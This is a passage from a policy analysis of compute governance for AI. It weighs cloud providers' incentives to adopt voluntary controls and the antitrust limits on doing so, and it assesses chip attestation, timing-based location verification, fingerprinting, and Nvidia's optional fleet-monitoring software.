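As a *securer*, the provider protects models and data from theft with guards, firewalls and up-to-date firmware. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought existing defenses were probably good enough against opportunists if customers also took precautions, but not against persistent, well-funded experts.

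As a *record keeper*, a cloud company stores information about who used how much compute, most of which it already keeps for billing. The records would help investigators after an accident, and in aggregate they would help a government track AI development.

As a *verifier*, a cloud company checks who its customers are and whether they are doing what they say. It can estimate the computation behind a job by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the hours rented and an assumed rate of use. Power draw and network traffic can help it tell a large training run from other work. But it can't check finer details, such as which data a model learned from, without seeing the customer's code or data.

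As an *enforcer*, a cloud company slows, limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules. Cloud companies routinely close accounts, but stopping one model without disrupting the customer's other work is much harder.

Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could add safety conditions to their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government. Their main proposal, though, is that the law should require providers to help check whether developers comply with AI rules and respond when they don't. They found that new rules, including the EU's AI Act, lacked strong ways to do either.

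They warn that a provider makes a poor checker when it is close to the developer it is supposed to check. Google trains models in its own data centers, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers that rent from them. Both sides of such a partnership profit from fast progress, which gives them unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. A cloud company knows these customers best and is therefore best placed to oversee them, but it also has the least reason to be strict with them because it shares in their success.

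Heim and colleagues would therefore have the government check the providers' work through spot inspections, a whistleblower scheme and perhaps licensing. Their plan built on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so it has lost its original legal basis.

### When a seller adopts a control

Suppose no law requires anything. A profit-seeking cloud company or chipmaker will adopt a compute control if what it gains from trusted customers, avoided liability and avoided regulation exceeds what it spends on the control plus the profit it loses on customers who leave. As an inequality:

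**T + L + R > C + M**

T is the extra profit from customers who come, stay or pay more because they trust the seller. L is the liability the seller can expect to avoid, and R is the expected cost of the regulation it avoids. C is the cost of building and running the control. M is the profit lost from customers whom the seller refuses or who go elsewhere to escape the control.

L can be negative, because taking more care can increase a company's liability. In 1991 a court ruled that the online service CompuServe wasn't liable for defamation because the court believed, wrongly, that CompuServe couldn't screen what its users uploaded. In 1995 another court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher, with a publisher's heavier liability, because Prodigy did screen its message boards. As Zittrain recounts, the Prodigy court thought that a company that screened would have to compare T with L,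 by seeing whether the revenue from customers who wanted screening covered the cost of insuring against whatever the screening missed.

Congress reversed the result for online speech in 1996. It is unclear whether the same protection would cover a cloud company that examines its customers' AI workloads. If it doesn't, the company's lawyers might advise against examining them. Kraakman describes a similar problem inside firms: a firm may monitor its employees less closely if what it finds can be used to convict the firm.

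Concern for reputation restrains a company only if others can find out what it did. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy, 2001) disputes the common assumption that banks and auditors protect their reputations by refusing to vouch for bad companies. It argues that a rational gatekeeper weighs the fee it can earn today against the reputation it might lose later. Investors find out when a company they bought into collapses, but the public may never learn which cloud company rented out the chips used in a cyberattack. A cloud company that skips its checks therefore risks less harm to its reputation than a careless auditor does.

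### Controls that buyers will pay for

T can be large when a control protects the buyer. If the control protects only outsiders, T is close to zero or negative, because the buyer gets extra paperwork or a new way to lose its service.

| Control | What the buyer gains | What outsiders gain | Would buyers pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Keeps its data from the cloud company | Little, and misuse becomes harder to see | Yes |
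| Attestation shown to the buyer | Evidence that its work runs on the chips and software it chose | Little | Yes |
| Attestation shown to a regulator | Nothing, unless it wants to prove its own good conduct | Evidence of what a chip is running | Rarely |
| Location verification | Evidence that its data stays in the right country | Evidence of smuggling | Some would |
| Remote disabling | Makes its chips less attractive to thieves, but someone else could turn them off | A way to stop stolen or misused chips | Few would |
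| KYC checks | Very little | Dangerous customers find it harder to hide | No |
| Reporting of large training runs | Nothing | Warning of powerful new models | No |
| Limits on use | Very little | Fewer dangerous uses | No |

Attestation appears twice because its value depends on who receives the signed statement. A bank can use the statement to check its supplier, and a government can use the same statement to check the bank. The market could therefore spread the technology widely without anyone using it for AI safety. That would still be useful, because a later law could require that a feature chips already have be used for safety.

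A seller may also have its own reasons to adopt a control that no buyer wants. For example, checking customers' identities helps it avoid fraud and unpaid bills. But a dangerous customer with a good credit record passes that kind of check.

In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) make the best case for relying on buyers. They argue that uncertainty about AI risk is a major reason businesses hold back from using AI, so a supplier that reduces that uncertainty will sell more. To keep sales up, some AI suppliers already offer unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover customers' legal losses. Buyers also enforce their own rules without a regulator, because a supplier that fails an audit loses the contract.

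They express a buyer's view of an AI project as a risk-adjusted value:

**RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)**

E(X) is the average return the buyer expects, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that variation. Suppose a hospital group expects to make $10 million from an AI system, give or take $8 million, and has a λ of 0.5. The project is then worth $6 million to the group. If confidential computing and a right to audit the supplier cut the variation to $6 million, the project is worth $7 million. The group would therefore pay up to $1 million for those protections without a law requiring them, even though its average return hasn't changed.

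But the formula also implies a limit to this demand. E(X) is the buyer's own return, and Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that it excludes harm to others unless someone deliberately adds it. They also note that λ falls when a technology is fashionable. They don't claim that market forces alone can protect society, and they want standard disclosures about AI systems to inform the decisions of buyers, insurers and investors. Disclosure would help buyers that already care about a supplier's conduct toward outsiders, but it wouldn't give other buyers a reason to care.

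### What happens to a refused customer

For controls that protect outsiders, M, the customers who leave, causes most of the trouble. Suppose someone wants to rent 1,000 chips for 90 days, and a careful cloud company turns them away because they won't say who owns them. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip per hour, the rental would have cost $5.4 million. Less careful sellers guess why the customer has come to them and charge 20 percent more, so the refusal adds $1.08 million to the customer's bill but doesn't prevent the rental.

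The restriction still helps a little, because a higher price will deter buyers whose projects were barely worth doing. A criminal group that expects to steal $50 million will pay, and so will a government. The $1.08 million goes to sellers who don't vet their customers, which gives other sellers a reason to stop vetting theirs.

If the careful company has a waiting list, it loses almost nothing by refusing a customer, because it can rent the chips to the next one in line. If it has idle chips, it loses most of the $5.4 million, because a chip costs nearly as much to own when nobody is using it. Refusals should therefore be more common when chips are scarce.

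How many sellers have to join before refusal actually blocks someone? Say the world has N chips for rent, a fraction v of them idle, and the customer needs q. If sellers with a share s of the market refuse, the idle chips still within reach number (1 − s) · v · N. The refusal works when that is less than q, or:

**s > 1 − q / (v · N)**

If 2 million chips are for rent and 10 percent of them are idle, 200,000 are available. To block a customer who wants 1,000 chips, sellers with more than 99.5 percent of the market have to refuse. For a customer who wants 60,000, 70 percent is enough. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 60,000 chips for 90 days, on Heim and colleagues' rather generous estimate, and renting them at $2.50 per chip per hour would cost $324 million.

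The formula assumes that idle chips are equally useful wherever they are. Large training runs have needed chips close together, and few companies have clusters that large, so the necessary share may be lower for the biggest jobs. But a lax seller could end a smaller tenant's lease to make room for someone paying 20 percent more. A customer could also split its work among several sellers, none of which would see the whole. With more time, lax sellers could buy more chips.

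So voluntary refusal has some chance of stopping a company that wants to train a frontier model, but very little chance of stopping a criminal who needs a few hundred chips for a few weeks. Customers can evade national laws too. Heim and colleagues warn that a country acting alone would push risky projects into countries with weaker oversight, and they consider a "club" in which only countries with proper oversight could buy the best chips. But evading a national law is harder than evading one company's policy, because the customer has to find a seller outside the law's reach instead of just opening an account with another company.

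The chip designer is the seller best placed to close these gaps. Nvidia could refuse to supply any cloud company that didn't check its customers, and because so many cloud companies depend on its chips, that one decision could cover most of the market. But Nvidia has little commercial incentive to do this, because it would lose sales to every cloud company that chose another chip, while almost all the benefit would go to third parties.

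### Why sellers can't simply agree to refuse

Sellers who don't want to lose customers by acting alone could all promise to refuse the same ones, so that a refused customer couldn't go to a competitor. Competition law makes this risky. American courts call an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone a group boycott, and it can be illegal even when its purpose seems good.

In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers who refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court held that the boycott would have been illegal even if the copying was also illegal. In 1978 it ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court reasoned that Congress had decided in favor of competition and that a private group couldn't overrule that decision by appealing to safety.

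Some joint refusals are legal. Courts weigh the benefits of many such agreements against the harm to competition, and they are more suspicious when the companies involved dominate the market. This is a problem for compute controls, because a refusal has to cover most of the market to work. A boycott by a few small cloud companies would be legally safer but wouldn't stop anyone from getting compute.

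Sharing information is also a problem. To catch a customer who splits a training run among several clouds, the companies would have to tell each other who is renting what. Heim and colleagues mention that this carries antitrust risk and that the data is commercially sensitive.

Companies have safer options. Each can decide by itself to refuse a customer, and a standards body can publish a procedure for customer checks that each company is free to adopt. A statute would remove most of the difficulty, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another. It could also give refused customers a way to appeal. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article on private firms that act as public enforcers, warns that a badly designed system of this kind gives companies broad, unaccountable power. A few cloud companies would have a great deal of that power if they could jointly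 shut a developer out of the market.

### Self-regulation under threat of law

The remaining term in the inequality is R, the regulation that a company avoids. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models it as a contest over entry. In an ordinary market, an established firm may keep a rival out by making entry unprofitable. In the paper's model, the potential entrant is the public, which can enter politics and demand a law. Because this takes organizing and lobbying, companies can keep the public out by treating it somewhat better, until a law is no longer worth the effort. The paper also found that American firms released fewer toxic chemicals as the threat of regulation grew.

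Companies can forestall a law by voluntarily adopting just enough controls that campaigning for it is no longer worthwhile. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a strict law on compute would be worth $100 million to the public and would cost $30 million to get passed. If companies do nothing, the public gains $70 million by campaigning. If they adopt controls worth slightly more than $70 million to the public, the law would add less than $30 million, so nobody campaigns. If a campaign would cost $80 million, controls worth slightly more than $20 million are enough, and if it would cost more than $100 million, companies don't need to adopt any. Companies therefore have to offer less when the threat of a law is less credible.

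Each company would also prefer that the others do the work of forestalling regulation. Suppose five cloud companies face a rule that would cost each of them $100 million, and a voluntary control would cost each $10 million. If all five adopt the control, the chance of the rule falls from 60 percent to 30 percent, which saves each an expected $30 million. If only one adopts it, the chance might fall to 58 percent, so that company spends $10 million to save an expected $2 million. But if four have already adopted it and the chance is down to 45 percent, the fifth can spend $10 million to save an expected $15 million. No company wants to go first, but once most have joined, the rest have good reason to follow. An industry association could help them adopt the control together, if it took care to comply with antitrust law.

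Some evidence suggests that whether the last company joins a voluntary program affects demand for strict regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the American Political Science Review, reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

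The public may or may not be better off when firms restrict themselves. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, the public gets a weaker version of what it wanted without having to fight for it. De Bettignies and Robinson describe a more cynical possibility, in which firms lobby for bad rules and then profit from looking like good citizens by comparison. For instance, a chipmaker could lobby against mandatory location checks and then sell them as an optional service.

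If this theory is right, voluntary adoption may depend on the prospect of a law. For a control that buyers don't want and courts don't reward, R is nearly all of the gain. R is close to zero when no law is in prospect. The same is true when a law is certain, because companies can no longer prevent it, although they may still start early to save money or influence the details. The incentive is strongest when a law looks likely but companies think they can still change the outcome.

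In December 2026, location verification is near the late end of that range. A chipmaker is unlikely to stop the defense bill by adopting verification voluntarily now, but it might persuade the Commerce Department to accept the method the chipmaker already uses. Reporting of training runs by cloud companies is at the other end. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs, so they had a rule to try to prevent by reporting voluntarily. That proposal has stalled, so under the theory they now have little reason to report anything.

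The theory also predicts that once a voluntary scheme has headed off the threat of a law, each company saves money by letting its control lapse, and the public has to start organizing again. A cloud company can quickly drop a customer check by changing its internal policy. A feature built into a chip stays there for the life of the chip, though the chip's owner may be able to switch it off.

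## Engineering tests: what chip features can prove

An operator that can switch off a control could do so and still claim that it is on. An insurer that gives a discount for attestation, or a hospital that pays extra for confidential computing, therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty.

Site visits and serial numbers don't always prove that chips are where they are supposed to be. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The men allegedly set out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from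 a local law firm during the inspection. A replica with a convincing sticker still can't produce the missing chip's digital signature.

### How attestation works

Attestation begins at the factory, where the manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip. The key is meant to stay on the chip. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key, which lets anyone check the chip's signature without knowing the secret key.

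When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of each piece of firmware it loads. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the original. The signed report contains these hashes, according to *cgpu-attest*, an open-source checking tool by the developer doflink.

The party that wants proof, called the verifier, sends the chip a random number. The chip adds the number to its report and signs both with its key. Because the number is new each time, the operator can't pass off an old report as a current one.

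The verifier then checks the signature, confirms that Nvidia hasn't revoked the certificate, and compares the hashes with reference values for genuine firmware. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a setup in which a customer can run this comparison on its own machine, but the reference values and the certificate's status still come from Nvidia. Intel (2026) offers an outside verification service that checks a server's central processor and its Nvidia chips together. An auditor can then deal with a second company, but the keys inside the AI chips are still Nvidia's, so anyone who relies on attestation has to trust the chip's designer.

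Confidential computing is a commercial use of attestation. Suppose a hospital wants to analyze patient records on rented chips. Its software runs in a protected area of the server's central processor, which encrypts everything it sends to the AI chip. The hospital sends the key to its encrypted records only after checking signed reports from both the processor and the chip. If the cloud company has left the protected mode off, the reports show it, and the hospital withholds the key. The hospital can repeat this check at the start of every job.

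CENSUS, a security firm, tested attestation on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and Nvidia H100 chips, and the core steps worked as expected. Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows how to check that all the H100s in a server, and the switches connecting them, are in protected mode and wired together as expected. Intel's service does the same kind of check for the newer B200.

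Some policy papers don't reflect this recent change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 possible controls, states that confidential computing doesn't yet support jobs that use more than one AI chip. But Ansari's broader concern still holds. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips in many servers, and valid reports from single servers don't prove that all the servers worked on the same declared job.

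### What the signature leaves out

A valid attestation report proves which chip replied, that its firmware is genuine, and whether its protected mode is on. Together with a report from the central processor, it can also identify the software that started the job. It doesn't prove where the chip is (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026, *5G CATS*).

It also doesn't prove who owns the chip, because the chip keeps the same key when it is sold. Google has partly filled this gap for its own cloud. According to Flashbots, a research group that works on blockchain systems, Google now runs a public registry where anyone can check whether an attested host machine belongs to Google. Customers of smaller cloud companies can't count on having an equivalent.

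Attestation also can't reveal a job's purpose. A common program for training models has the same hash whether the model learns to find tumors or to write malicious software. An auditor could require one exact, approved program and check that nothing else was running, but then the customer would need approval for every code change, which few businesses would accept for ordinary work.

Only the chips that an operator presents can sign reports. If a company has 10,000 chips and presents 9,000, all 9,000 reports can be correct, and an insurer would still need a reliable list of what the company bought to notice that 1,000 are missing. No single chip feature would show outside auditors the whole site. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes giving them attestation results together with footage from tamper-evident cameras and records of who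 entered the building.

Finally, someone with physical access to a chip and enough skill can defeat any scheme that depends on a stored key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tries to fix this weakness. How much it matters depends on who is cheating. Ansari separates commercial companies trying to save money from well-funded criminals and from governments, and argues that protection against the first two only has to make cheating cost more than complying. Insurers mostly deal with commercial companies. A cloud company might misreport its settings to get a cheaper policy, but it is much less likely to take apart its own expensive hardware. Export officials have to worry about smugglers and governments, so evidence good enough for an insurer may not be good enough for them.

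### Turning time into distance

To prove a chip's location, engineers can use the speed of light. A signal in glass fiber travels about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km in a millisecond. A message to a chip has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 km of distance:

**maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km per second**

If a server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip and gets a signed reply 5 milliseconds later, the chip must be within 500 km. It can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. But the chip could be in Malaysia, since Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km away.

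A faster reply narrows the area, but not always enough. A reply in half a millisecond would put the chip within 50 km of the server, but the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is just across the strait from Singapore. It is therefore much easier to use timing to show an export official that a chip is outside China than to show a bank that a chip is in Singapore, where its contract requires its data to stay. Places close to China are also difficult. Taiwan is about 130 km from the mainland at the narrowest point, so a chip on its west coast may need a reference server close enough for it to reply in little more than a millisecond.

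An operator can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. Adding 15 milliseconds to the reply in the example raises the total to 20 milliseconds and expands the possible area to a circle with a radius of 2,000 km. The delay makes the verifier less certain of the chip's location, but it can't make a distant chip appear closer to Singapore. The round trip over fiber to a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, takes at least 38 milliseconds.

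A slow reply to a location check doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled, because the reply may have met heavy traffic or taken a roundabout route. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time one-sided evidence because a fast reply shows that a chip is near, but a slow one doesn't show that it's far away. Honest owners can use the check to prove that their chips are in the right region, but smugglers can let it fail, so location verification is useful only if failure has consequences. A law could impose them, and so could an insurance policy or a cloud contract that treats repeated failures as a breach.

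The 100 km rule assumes ordinary fiber. Microwave links and some newer hollow fibers carry signals at close to the full speed of light, about 300,000 km a second, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. The chip in the example would then be within 750 km of Singapore, which still rules out mainland China.

### From formula to working system

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), the founding study of this method, rejected satellite positioning as the main approach because satellite signals may not reach chips inside a data center and are easy to fake. Timing is far less precise, with errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, but much harder to fake.

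A later implementation note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, sets out the practical steps. Most AI chips can't communicate with the internet directly, so the server's central processor has to relay the chip's signed messages. Several reference servers, known as landmarks, each send about 20 signals and keep the fastest reply, because network traffic can only slow a signal down. Each landmark's fastest reply sets a maximum distance to the chip, which defines a circle around the landmark, and the chip's possible location is the area where all the circles overlap. If the result looks suspicious, the landmarks repeat the measurements over hours or days before anyone accuses the owner.

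The note recommends a riskier way to convert time into distance than the speed-of-light rule. The landmarks would first send signals to one another to learn how far a signal usually travels in a given time, then set a limit that covers about 95 percent of these observations. This gives much smaller circles, because real signals rarely travel at top speed or in a straight line, but it gives up the physical guarantee. An operator with an unusually direct private line could send signals faster than the limit assumes and appear closer than it is. An insurer that only needs to know whether a chip is on the right continent would do better with the larger speed-of-light circles, because no private fiber line can carry signals faster than light.

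Timing checks also can't find a chip that is switched off. *Near-Term Verification Methods* notes that the check works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it misses diversion during shipping or storage. This is a serious gap, because smugglers often move chips through shell companies in countries such as Malaysia before anyone turns them on. The exporter would notice only that some chips never came online.

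### What the location tests found

Engineers have demonstrated location verification on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers rented from Google, which suggests that nobody would need to build a special network. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page campaigning for the bill, puts the precision at about 50 miles (80 km). Neither source gives the number of chips tested or mentions anyone trying to fool the system. *Near-Term Verification Methods* supports the idea but calls the H100 prototype "rudimentary." The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but it doesn't establish an error rate that an insurer could use to set a price.

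Research on ordinary internet servers provides better numbers on precision. According to the implementation note, one study located machines in Europe to within 100 km with 80 landmarks, and another reached similar precision in the United States with 450. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

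IAPS estimates that the method would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, according to Transformer. The firmware might cost less than $1 million to develop. If a million chips shared the network, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year, so cost is not a good reason to reject the method.

Estimates of how soon location verification could be ready vary. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but estimates two to four years. Some of the difference probably comes from the level of security each estimate assumes. Nvidia has built optional software on the same principle, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip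 smuggling*.

The most detailed published measurements are by Alpay and Alpay, who tested what a customer could check without help from Nvidia or the cloud company. They rented machines and timed signals between them and public reference points, or probes, around the world. For a machine with a B200 chip, 169 probes responded. One gave a physically impossible time, probably because its owner had registered it in the wrong place, and the researchers discarded it. The other 168 put the machine within 44 km of the data center where it was supposed to be. The nearest probe got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so by the formula the machine was at most 79 km from it. The measurements ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried.

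Results were weaker where reference points were sparser or farther away. With 167 probes, the researchers placed an older V100 within 270 km of its declared site. When they tested a machine said to be in Sofia, they reached only 30 of 48 reference points, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. That ruled out New York and Singapore but not Reykjavik.

A business customer could run a test like this today, without waiting for anyone to adopt a control. But the replies in the B200 test came from the server's network connection, not from the AI chip. Alpay and Alpay argue that a separate physical test of the chip closes this gap. That claim seems too strong, because the physical test takes much longer than a network reply, and a cheat could answer the two tests from different places. Nobody tried to cheat in these tests, so they show only how well the method measures machines whose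 operators are honest.

### Recognizing a chip by its physical quirks

No two chips come out of a factory exactly alike. Tee and Happel propose recording each chip's quirks before sale and later using them, instead of a stored key, to identify the chip.

Tee and Happel's test makes the parts of a chip race to update a shared counter. The order in which they finish depends on tiny physical differences. The verifier supplies a number that changes the details of the race, so the operator can't reuse an old result. Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 chips and ran the test ten times on each with two different starting numbers, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the registered record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run identified the chip correctly 98.8 percent of the time. When they used the better match of two runs, they identified every chip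 correctly.

The accuracy is impressive for an early experiment, but 24 chips is a small sample. At the same single-run accuracy, a check of 10,000 chips would misidentify about 120 of them, and that accuracy would be harder to reach with so many more chips to tell apart. Tee and Happel say they still need to find out whether the results hold when chips age, are moved or run at different temperatures.

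The method is also awkward to combine with location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the verifier must subtract to find the signal's travel time. If an operator finished the run 1 percent faster, it would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to reach a chip 2,900 km away and return. Tee and Happel recognize this danger and write that only repeated attempts to break the method could show whether it is secure.

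Alpay and Alpay's physical test measures how long different parts of a chip take to reach its memory. The pattern of delays barely changed during six hours of heavy use, and it distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 every time. Because those are different products, the result doesn't show that the test can tell apart two chips of the same model. The test might still help a customer who suspects that a cloud company has supplied a cheaper model than the one on the bill.

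### The 5G proposal

Rajaraman and colleagues, engineers at Texas A&M University, proposed in 2026 putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package. The chip would answer a nearby cell tower directly, so the verifier wouldn't have to trust the server or the owner's network.

The design addresses variation in how quickly honest chips reply. They sometimes reply slowly, and a verifier has to accept those replies, so it sets its time limit above nearly all honest reply times. Someone running a chip elsewhere can exploit the gap between that limit and the fastest possible reply by passing messages through an approved site. Each millisecond of that gap allows about 100 km of extra cable.

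In simulations, ordinary 5G left a gap of 39 milliseconds, and the system rejected every dishonest reply only when the chip was at least 2,000 km from the approved site. A faster kind of 5G, which some factories use, cut the gap to 2.6 milliseconds and the distance to 300 km. But the researchers simulated one chip per cell tower, with no other traffic, and built no hardware. A real system would need redesigned chips, and every approved data center would need a private cell run by someone other than the chips' owner.

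Rajaraman and colleagues' most useful result for insurers concerns disabling chips remotely. Their simulated verifier wrongly rejected about one honest reply in a thousand. When a single rejection permanently locked the chip, 11 of 20 honest chips stopped working within 1,000 checks. They therefore suggest short-lived permits that the chip renews after each successful check, so that a false alarm only pauses its work. In a replay of the simulated data with these permits, no honest chip stopped for more than one round. An insurer that covers a data center's lost income would have good reason to refuse a permanent lock, since the control itself could cause a claim.

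### Counting computation and checking workloads

Engineers have made much less progress on the controls that AI safety policy needs most, those that show what a chip is doing. Ansari rates each control as usable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Software-based location checks count as near-term, but most controls that would reveal or limit a chip's work need more research.

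A meter inside the chip could count its arithmetic operations and show when a training run crossed a legal threshold. The H100 already has counters that do something similar, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, several generations of chips without one would be in use.

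Cloud companies can estimate the total from their billing records, a method that Ansari rates as usable now. But the insurer has to trust those records, and they don't cover chips that a developer owns itself. Electricity use could provide a separate check. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned test site that aims to estimate an H100's computation from its power draw to within 10 percent. If that worked on real jobs, an auditor could distinguish a training run at half of the EU's threshold from one above it. Lucid sells such technology, but the tests would be more independent than any described so far, because a government-funded institute would design the attacks without showing Lucid the plan, and the partners would publish failures as well as successes.

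Software can also guess what kind of job is running. Ansari reports that one system used signs such as power use and network traffic to recognize AI training 95 percent of the time across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. These signs reveal only that training is taking place, and a drug company's model may look just like a weapons program's.

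Proving what a model learned would take more cooperation. In one proposed method, a developer saves copies of its model during training and records which data it used between one copy and the next. An inspector then reruns a few randomly chosen stretches of training and checks that the results match the saved copies. Researchers have not yet made this secure or efficient enough for frontier models, and the inspector would need a trusted place to handle the developer's secrets.

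*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), published by an Oxford research group, proposes monitoring the cables instead. Optical splitters would copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips, and a separate facility would check it against the declared work. A gateway device would block hidden messages to keep a developer from secretly sending out the results of undeclared jobs. The design's advantage is that it doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, but the group has yet to build a demonstration device.

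### Sealed enclosures

The most ambitious proposal would combine many of these controls in one device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

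The second processor could certify, for example, that a developer had used less than a certain amount of computation to train a model, without revealing the exact amount or anything about the model. It could also enforce rules, for instance by pausing a large training run until the model passed a safety test. The owner, a regulator or a group of governments could set the rules, depending on how the parties agreed to configure the device.

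Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the sealed device is possible, but admit that early ones may have to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. They also hope that private demand will pay for part of the work. Companies already want confidential computing to protect their models and data, and each improvement to it brings the sealed device closer. Private demand could plausibly pay for encryption and attestation, but it is less likely to pay for a processor that can stop its owner's training run.

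Chip designers may have commercial reasons to build some of these controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some customers connect large numbers of cheap gaming chips to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. A control that detected or limited such clusters would protect sales of the more expensive data center chips. But a control built for this purpose would monitor gaming chips, not the data center chips that frontier developers use.

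Customers who need their data to stay in one country are a more promising source of demand. Engineers at Intel, Telefónica, Oracle and Aryaka have drafted a technical standard for combining attestation with proof of location. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Smith, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents the standard as a way to protect customers' work, not as a tool for export control. It is an early draft that no standards body has adopted.

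Ansari is pessimistic about what companies will do without a law. He thinks voluntary action can realistically cover billing records, attestation of workloads, closing customers' accounts and companies' own approval rules for large training runs. He considers controls that need new hardware or cooperation between companies "effectively unavailable." Nvidia's optional location software is a partial exception because it needs neither new hardware nor agreement with competitors, but Nvidia built it while Congress was considering a mandate.

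The table below follows Ansari's ratings where they are still current and adjusts them for the newer products and tests.

| Control | What it can prove | To whom | Readiness in December 2026 | Could an underwriter or auditor rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of the chip | Which chip replied, that its firmware is genuine, and whether protected mode is on | Anyone the operator allows to check | On sale | Yes, with a full list of the operator's chips and little risk of physical attack |
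| Confidential computing | That a job runs where the machine's operator can't read it | Mainly the customer | On sale, including for several chips in one server | Yes, for the risk of data leaks. It makes misuse harder to see |
| Location verification by timing | That a running chip is within a certain distance of a server | Whoever runs the servers, and anyone they inform | Prototypes and early products | Yes, for broad regions. Not for chips near a border, in storage or in transit |
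| Physical fingerprint | That a chip is the same one as before | Whoever holds the original record | Small experiments | Not yet |
| Location verification by 5G | That a chip is near an approved cell tower | Whoever runs the check | Simulation | No |
| Totals from billing records | Roughly how much computation a customer rented | The cloud company and anyone it informs | In use | Yes, as far as they trust the company's books |
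| Metering inside the chip | How much computation a chip performed | A regulator, insurer or auditor | Needs research | No |
| Workload verification | What a job did, or how a developer trained a model | A regulator, insurer or auditor | Needs research, except for checks that an exact known program is running | Only for an exact known program |
| Sealed enclosure with a second processor | That nobody has tampered with the chip, and that its work followed set rules | Anyone who trusts the design | Needs research | No |
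| Remote disabling | Nothing by itself, since it only penalizes a failed check | Not applicable | Needs research | No. A false alarm could cause a loss |

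## Market record: what chipmakers and cloud companies did without a mandate

In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Within a year it announced that some customers would have to use the software, although no law required them to. Cloud companies changed much less over the same period, and many kept renting chips to Chinese companies, which was legal.

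### Nvidia's fleet software

American politicians wanted chip tracking well before Nvidia offered any. In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was planning a bill to verify where chips were after they were sold, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act the same week. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location checks. Meanwhile, China's top cybersecurity regulator called Nvidia in to ask whether its chips had backdoors that the United States could use.

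Nvidia had privately demonstrated its software for some months before the news came out that December. According to a Reuters report in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, the software estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia said that data flows only one way, so its servers can't send commands to the chip, and that there is "no kill switch."

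Nvidia presented the software mainly as a maintenance tool. Its blog post announcing the service described an opt-in program that a data center operator installs on its own servers. The program sends data on power use, temperature, memory, errors and software settings to an Nvidia-hosted dashboard, so the operator can spot a failing chip early. The dashboard can group machines by site, but the post does not mention smuggling or explain how the software could check a site's location.

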